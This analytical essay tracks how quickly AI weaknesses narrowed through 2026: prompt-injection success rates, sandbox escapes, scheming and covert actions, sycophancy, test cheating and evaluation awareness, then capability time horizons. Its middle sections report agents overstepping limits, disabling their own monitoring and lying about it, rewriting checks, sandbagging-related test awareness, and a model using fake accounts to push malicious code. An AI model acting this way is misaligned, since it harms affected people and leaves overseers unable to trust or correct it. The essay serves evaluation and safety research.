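The results from late 2025 were poor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate within a hundred attempts would be 99% (1 − 0.953^100), so Opus 4.5 must have been reliably safe in some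 situations and reliably weak in others.

Attack success also varied greatly by type of task. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards outside the model lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

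By the summer, Claude models were scoring so close to perfect on the older Gray Swan test that Anthropic stopped using it. The replacement has 28 new scenarios, and the version Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 63%, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed.

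Anthropic also tested its recent models together in July, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. "Auto mode" adds software that checks what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions. The other columns show results without such safeguards.

| Model, 2026 release | Coding | Operating a screen | Web browsing | Web browsing, auto mode |
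|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5, June | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, June | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate fell by 88% in web browsing and by 92% in the other two settings, in about two months. In web browsing, the outside safeguards made an even larger difference, cutting the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% without any change to the model.

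OpenAI made a similar advance by training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so about 18 times fewer succeeded. On a newer set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the chance of success within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The two tests measure success differently, but the larger gain came on OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, which may resemble the attacks used in training. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, which came from the smaller set that Anthropic used, where Sol scored 20.0% instead of 27.0%.

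Attackers who adapt to a particular model generally succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. Anthropic's July tests of coding and screen use account for this with an attacker that learns from its attempts, although in the coding tests it had learned from attempts on earlier models.

### What improves along with general capability

These gains could have come from work on the weakness itself or from spillover. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a way to investigate this in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety. They define the term as presenting general capability improvements as safety progress, and they asked which safety tests make that easy.

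Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

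| Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Accurate confidence (calibration error) | 20% |
| Avoiding social bias, three tests | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three tests | −43% to −28% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% |

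About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. With only 26 models, correlations weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be due to chance. The results for bias and for two of the three jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get a model to break its developer's rules, are therefore best read as showing no clear relationship with capability.

The result can depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, also rewards accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model that always has confidence p, the score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. Such a model scores 0.24 if its confidence and accuracy are both 60%, but about 0.05 if they are both 95%. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1%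 correlation. They also found that chat models had 11.5% more calibration error on average than models without chat training.

The study helps explain the mixed record on factual errors. Knowing more correct answers depends largely on general capability, so accuracy on AA-Omniscience could rise through spillover. Knowing when to decline to answer is largely a separate skill, which fits the contrasts between Llama and Gemma and between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini. Developers have to prioritize this skill, and doing so lowers their models' scores on tests that reward guessing.

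The study didn't test prompt injection against agents, but more recent results suggest that developers' priorities mattered more than general capability there too. Browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, a more capable model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* lists a rate of 5.9% for Mythos Preview, so Mythos 5 was about five times as vulnerable as its less advanced predecessor. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Turning reasoning off made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in coding, at 17.4%, but less vulnerable in the browser, at 17.8%.

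There is also some evidence for spillover. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan test, Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had an attack success rate of 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for the weaker Terra and 43.9% for the weaker Luna. But Sol was barely more robust than GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and the large improvement came only with Astra, for which OpenAI had expanded its training against attacks. This training resembles the adversarial training that produced slow progress in image classifiers. It seems to have worked much faster here, although the attacks and standards of success differ too much for a direct comparison.

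### When a low rate is still too high

A low failure rate in testing can still produce many failures in use. If agents take ten million actions and 0.1% go wrong, that is 10,000 failures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

For prompt injection, the number of failures also depends on how often agents encounter an attack. Suppose agents read ten million web pages, and one in a thousand contains planted instructions. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, about 20 of the 10,000 attacks would succeed. But attackers control the number of attempts, and many agents can read the same planted page. If those agents all run on the same model, an attack that works on one is likely to work on many others, so many could fail at once.

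Even a measured rate of zero leaves room for doubt. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars gives an upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, of

−ln(0.05) / 129 ≈ 2.3%

if the scenarios are independent and typical of real use. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and new kinds of attack could still make the result out of date. In December 2025, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account therefore also needs to limit what the agent can do without a person's approval.

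## Cheating, overstepping limits and deception

An agent can also do harm when no attacker is involved. It may fake the result of a task it can't finish, use a password without permission, or tell the user that a job is done when it isn't. Developers test for this by staging situations where misconduct would give a model an advantage and counting how often it misbehaves. Misconduct rates have fallen quickly since 2025 in several of these tests.

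A low rate of misconduct is harder to interpret than a high score on a test of ability, because a model can behave well just because it recognises that it is in a test, and then behave differently in real use. Recognising the test isn't enough to let it complete a task such as finding a button on a screen.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. It gave the sandbox deliberate weaknesses and counted how often the models used credentials, such as passwords, or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell by 92% in the five months between the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026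 and that of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Almost all of the fall had happened by September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Targeted effort is a more likely cause than a loss of ability. Incidents that came to light in July and August had given Anthropic a strong reason to work on the problem, and the newer models hadn't become less able to get out. Mythos 5.2 was Anthropic's strongest model in cybersecurity and rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in another of the company's tests.

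Other kinds of conduct didn't all improve together. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knew to be false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low. Good conduct seems to be several separate skills, and a developer can improve one while another gets worse.

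### Training against covert actions

The most informative public experiment is in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The paper studies covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles under which a model should take no covert actions, should not strategically deceive people, and should report conflicts between its instructions instead of secretly resolving them. They trained o3 and o4-mini on worked examples in which the model reasoned about these principles before acting, then used reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that followed them.

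The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, both about a 30-fold reduction. The researchers also applied the training to a model they had already trained to pursue a hidden goal, and it largely stopped pursuing that goal. More determined probing still revealed misbehaviour.

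The 30-fold figure is less certain because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness caused some of the good behaviour, because covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated a situation as a test and more common when it didn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

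### Flattery in GPT-4o and later models

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began to praise bad ideas and reinforce users' doubts and anger. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the formal tests and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

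OpenAI then began to measure sycophancy and train against it. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. That is a 64% reduction, a little over three months after the failed update. Spillover from general capability gains is unlikely to explain the drop, since Ren and colleagues had found that more capable chat models were generally more prone to repeat a user's preferred answer.

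The same document gives early figures from real conversations, in which sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users. These figures are better evidence than the test score, because an ordinary conversation contains few signs that the model is being tested.

Later scores are harder to compare. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored well on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. Those scores come from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for auditing behaviour, which rates models from 1 to 10. The rating combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so it doesn't show what share of replies were flattering.

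### Cheating on impossible tasks

In another test, a model gets programming tasks that it can't complete honestly. It can admit this or cheat, for example by rewriting the checks so that a broken program passes. Anthropic runs the tasks once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt that tells the model not to cheat. The table shows the cheating rates from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Opus 4.7. All Things How gives the same figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

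| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 followed the instruction not to cheat much better than Opus 4.6 did, but its behaviour without the instruction hadn't changed. The improvement therefore only helps customers who think to add the instruction.

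The samples are small. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per model and prompt. If so, Opus 4.7 cheated 5 times after the instruction and Opus 4.6 cheated 15 times, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The differences in the first column could easily be due to chance.

Cheating is much rarer in less extreme conditions. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was willing to act against its developer's wishes to finish difficult tasks, but that it didn't have dangerous goals of its own. On that account, cheating rates are high on impossible tasks because those tasks give the model the strongest reason to act on that willingness.

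### The incidents of 2026

Agents also overstepped their limits in ways that affected real organisations. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

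ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so the models had far fewer than 481 million opportunities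 for this kind of misconduct.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

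Most of these incidents happened before the autumn, so they don't contradict the later drop in the sandbox test. If anything, they suggest that the 39% rate for Mythos 5 reflected a real problem. They can't show whether misconduct is becoming more or less common, because OpenAI hasn't published how many opportunities its agents had to misbehave, and both companies searched harder once they knew what to look for.

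OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against steady progress. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had been working hard on conduct, yet it produced a model that did worse. The episode also shows that conduct tests can still catch faults, since a model that always recognised tests and hid its misconduct would have passed.

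### How test awareness distorts the results

Test awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being evaluated, and it is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. This awareness probably spread through general progress, since developers have little reason to want it.

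To see how much this could matter, suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the test scenarios. It misbehaves at rate t when it is suspicious and at rate u when it isn't. The measured rate is then

m = a × t + (1 − a) × u

A model presumably has less reason to be suspicious in real use, so its rate of misbehavior there is closer to u. If a suspicious model never misbehaves, t is zero and u = m / (1 − a). Using the sandbox test's 3.1% for m and AISI's 96% for a, u would be 78%.

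That is a worst case and almost certainly far too high, because a model can consider that a situation *might* be a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a narrower measure for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal signals showed that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. With a at 43%, u is only 5.4%. Both shares come from different tests than the sandbox one, so neither result is an estimate of real behaviour. Together they show that a 3.1% rate reveals little unless someone also measures the effect of suspicion.

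On this narrower measure, growing awareness doesn't explain the fall in sandbox misconduct very well. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%, lower than for Mythos 5.2, yet the two models left the sandbox about equally often. If suspicion of being tested were the only reason the rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, the share of scenarios unaffected by it would have had to shrink by 92%. In Anthropic's audits, that share shrank only from 68% for Opus 5 in July to 57% for Mythos 5.2 in November. However, there is no matching figure for Mythos 5, and the sandbox scenarios may look more like tests than the audits do.

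A small experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a much larger effect. It used a honeypot, an environment that contains a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. With the normal prompt, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added a line to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rates were 53% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Fable 5.2.

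Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The newer model looked so honest at first that peralice suspected the graders of raising false alarms. Some of the alarms were correct, because the model had said its solutions used different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in the grader on an ordinary programming task.

According to peralice, Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and the big improvement is limited to recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is the most direct evidence so far that one of these falls is partly an effect of the test.

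Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation isn't real. In the four incidents Anthropic described, the models attacked real systems after being told that everything was simulated. If a model has learned to act according to the kind of test it seems to be in, it may be careful in tests of honesty but reckless in a cybersecurity exercise.

### Removing a fault or hiding it

The better results may reflect a real improvement in behaviour, if developers can train good conduct like any other skill. Alternatively, training against visible tests may have taught models to behave well only when they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both examined the Mythos 5 incident, agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether better training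 or test awareness explains why newer models did better.

The main evidence that developers can train models to behave better is that the improvements carry over to new situations. Training by OpenAI and Apollo reduced covert actions in situations unlike those the models had practised, and flattery fell in real conversations as well as in tests. The sandbox rate fell while the models' ability to break out was rising, as one would expect if developers had changed the models' behaviour and not their skills.

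Sceptics of the results point out that training can reward only what a grader sees. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. When they penalised it for writing these plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared. They then trained the models against misconduct that testers could provoke. The models stopped misbehaving without the phrase but still misbehaved with it. The experiment shows that a hidden fault can survive training and appear fixed. It does not show that ordinary training creates such faults, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

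Each explanation may be right about different faults. Flattery appears in ordinary conversations, where users and developers can see it, so suppressing it only in tests has little benefit for a model. Covert actions are rare and, by definition, concealed, so developers see them mostly in staged situations, which a model could learn to distinguish from real use.

Developers could settle much of this by running each scenario in matched versions, with and without signs that it is a test. Misconduct should stay low in the realistic version if training has removed a fault, and rise if the model has only learned to recognise tests. It rose for Fable 5.2 when peralice left out the line about a benchmark. In their post, cheema asks Anthropic to publish how much test awareness changes behaviour and in which direction. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either.

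Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that represent test awareness and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved more in some settings. Suppressing a signal can disturb other parts of a model, so this method works best as a check on matched scenarios. A third option is to keep some kinds of misconduct out of training and test for them afterwards, using scenarios that outsiders write and the developer never sees.

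The most convincing evidence would come from real use. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks turned off. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But most ordinary work offers no reason to break a rule, so a rate per opportunity would be more useful, such as how often a model doesn't use a password it comes across when using it would save an hour.

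Observing real use is getting harder, however. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, which works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected. Mythos 5.1 was among the best of the models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

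After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for Mythos 5.2.

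## How fast the gaps closed, and why the speeds differ

Some gaps in ability and conduct narrowed within months, while others took years. In the table, each gap is measured from the human baseline where there is one, and otherwise from a perfect score or zero failures. An asterisk marks a date inferred from products, publications or deals.

| Case | Effort visible from | Start | Later | Months | Share of gap closed | Still open |
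|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2014* | strong amateur | superhuman | about 36 | all (people) | nothing |
| Speech, telephone errors | 2011 | 23.6% | 5.1% | about 72 | all (people) | calls between relatives |
| Translation, Chinese to English, out of 6 | 2014* | 3.69 | 4.26 | about 24 | 60% (people) | whole documents |
| Protein structure, hardest targets | 2016* | about 60 | about 85 | 24 | about 80% (experiment) | groups of proteins |
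| Tool calling, retail tasks | June 2023 | 61.2% | 91.9% | 20 | 79% (perfect) | complex office systems |
| Long inputs, MRCR | 2023* | 18.5% | 78.3% | 5 | 73% (perfect) | tracking changes |
| Charts, CharXiv reasoning | 2023* | 47.1% | 88.9% | 24 | all (people) | floor plans |
| Finding buttons, ScreenSpot-Pro | October 2024* | 18.9% | 87.3% | 17 | 84% (perfect) | unfamiliar icons |
| Operating a computer, OSWorld | October 2024 | 22.0% | 72.5% | 16 | all (people) | long tasks, Apple systems |
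| Languages with passable translation into English | 2022 | 221 | 440 | 44 | no fixed goal | languages with little text |
| Reading clocks | none seen | 13.3% | 50.1% | 7 | 49% (people) | unusual dials |
| Puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3 | unknown | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 | 63% (perfect) | open-ended tasks |
| Wrong answers from memory | 2025* | 75% | 26% | 4 | 65% (zero) | knowing more answers |
| Planted instructions, web browsing | 2025* | 31.5% | 3.7% | 2 | 88% (zero) | attackers who adapt |
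| Leaving a weakened sandbox | July 2026* | 39% | 3.1% | 5 | 92% (zero) | conduct outside tests |
| Office work to an employer's standard | 2025* | 65% | 82% | 1 | about half (perfect) | finishing any task to standard |
| Robot tasks, five tests | 2019* | 17% | 43% | 15 | 31% (perfect) | hardest real-robot tasks |
| Image classifiers under attack | 2013* | 44% | 75% | 84 | 67% (people) | larger photographs |
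| Self-driving, miles per takeover | 2009 | 1,244 | 29,945 | 60 | no fixed goal | rare failures |

The month counts cover only the time between the two scores, so they can leave out earlier work. DeepMind had spent about two years on protein structure before its 2018 result, and OpenAI had offered function calling for a year before the first τ-bench score.

Because the periods differ in length, it helps to calculate how long each gap took to halve, assuming that it shrank at a steady rate:

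halving time = months × ln 2 / −ln(1 − share closed)

The gaps took about six months to close for finding buttons, nine for retail tool calls, ten for protein structure and 52 for image classifiers. Developers targeted all four, so effort alone can't explain an eightfold difference in speed.

Some of these gaps have narrowed further. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 96.3% on MRCR inputs of about 500,000 to 1 million tokens. It also reported results on transcribing printed sheet music, a skill that hardly anyone had tested. On a collection of string quartets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1, and Astra scored 0.84 about two months later. OpenAI doesn't explain the jump, but its size makes dedicated training or a change in input more likely than general progress.

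### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether the rapid growth METR had found in software also occurred in other domains. It compared nine existing benchmarks by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, so METR had to work backwards. It assumed that a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer:

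p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR added an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If only an overall score was available, it set β to about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then found the h at which the predicted average score matched the published one.

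If a model scores 75% on a test in which every task takes two minutes, the formula gives a time horizon of about seven minutes. If β were really 1.2, the horizon would be under four minutes. METR therefore warns that the method can be far off when a model's horizon is much longer or shorter than the test's typical task.

Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer and web use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate.

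Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR estimated this from drivers' records of how far the car went between takeovers, converting distance into time. If failures happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, so one takeover an hour gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. The records may be biased because drivers can choose to use the system only where they expect it to work.

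METR left video out of its main comparison because a video's length barely predicted how difficult the questions were. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

### Whether computer use caught up

METR couldn't tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because it had almost no examples besides OSWorld. Later results show that computer use did not stagnate. METR's formula gives a rough estimate of that progress if we treat the median task length as representative of the whole test.

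Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks, which implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which have a median length of 1.6 hours, implying a horizon of about 20 minutes. The two estimates agree fairly well considering how different the tests are. Steel.dev lists a September score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a modified version of *OSWORLD 2.0*, which implies about 65 minutes.

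In March 2025 the horizon for computer use was probably about two minutes, one-fiftieth of the roughly 100-minute horizon for software. Growth from two minutes to 65 in 18 months is five doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

Time horizons on software tasks grew at the same pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. The 27-hour horizon is about 25 times the estimate for computer use, down from about 50 times in March 2025.

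Even this narrowing may not be real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

So the evidence that computer use has improved as fast as software writing is clearer than the evidence that it has caught up. In the table, models have closed the whole gap with people on OSWorld because its tasks are short. On work that lasts hours, models are still much weaker at operating a computer than at writing software.

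### Why some gaps closed faster

The quickest gains came from fixing defects in the input or the answer's format. Constrained decoding eliminated the last format errors on OpenAI's test as soon as it was applied, and cropping the screen more than doubled OS-Atlas's score without any training. METR suspected a similar defect in computer use, because the OSWorld researchers had found inaccurate clicks in over 75% of 550 failed attempts. But METR noted that this might not explain the low scores on WebArena, where models can work from a page's underlying text. Once models could click accurately, their main remaining weakness was losing track of long tasks, which changing the screenshot would not fix.

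When a model lacks the skill itself, the supply of examples matters more. Programs can generate unlimited charts and tool calls, and models made most of their progress on both within two years. But text in a small language has to come from its speakers, and Meta's translation system improved little on the languages with the least text.

A model can practise on its own when scoring is automatic, but progress is less certain when a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. Yet automatic scoring and plentiful data don't guarantee fast progress, since image classifiers have had both from the beginning.

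Commercial demand seems to affect when developers start working on a capability more than how quickly they succeed. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which takes place in a simulated company, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Demand for driverless cars was at least as strong, but progress was slower.

Self-driving also has to meet a much stricter standard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. By METR's formula, a model's 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, if the slope β stays at 0.6. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would then reach 99% success only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

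Closing that gap takes 7.7 doublings, or a little over two years at the current pace in software. A car with a constant failure rate needs about 6.1 doublings to go from 50% to 99% on the same journey, which would take ten years at Tesla's rate. A strict standard therefore delays success in every domain, but the delay is much longer where doublings are slow.

### Gaps in ability as gaps in data

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the machine learning researcher Leandro von Werra offers a simpler explanation, which is that models do well on tasks they have trained on and tend to fail on new ones, so an uneven supply of data produces uneven abilities. On this view, the gap closes if developers provide enough good examples of a task.

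Programming had plenty of training material. GitHub holds 28 million public repositories, with the history of each change and discussions of what went wrong. Mathematics had less, so developers searched the web for exercises and generated more. The Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens this way. Scientific papers mostly record results and leave out the failed experiments and discussions behind them. Developers can't easily generate this missing material, because checking a scientific claim often requires an experiment.

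Von Werra also explains why rivals catch up so quickly once one model has a skill. They can train on that model's answers, a method called distillation, and need little else even if the skill was expensive to develop the first time. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, then passed much of the ability to smaller models by training them on R1's written reasoning.

The argument fits robot manipulation well, since recordings of physical work are scarce. It also fits professional judgement, where the useful material is often private and hard to verify. It fits self-driving less clearly, because companies have recorded enormous amounts of driving, though very little of it shows the rare situations in which their cars still fail. One can call this a data gap, but the explanation risks becoming circular if every remaining failure counts as proof that the right data were missing.

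Image classifiers are the clearest counterexample, since developers can generate unlimited correctly labelled training pictures. Results in robotics also count against von Werra's claim that models show no notable signs of generalisation. General language models took the lead in robotics by writing control code, so their skill at coding, where data is plentiful, made up for the scarcity of movement recordings, even if some robot training also helped.

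Von Werra acknowledges that examples alone can't teach one skill, knowing when to decline a question. A fixed set of examples can't reflect what a particular model knows, so a model trained to copy them may learn only to decline at a certain rate. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for recognising its own uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on its factual test fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The fall is consistent with better judgement about when to answer, whatever method OpenAI used.

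### How much could be spillover

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine results from many tests into one score, gives an idea of how much general progress could contribute to closing the gaps. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

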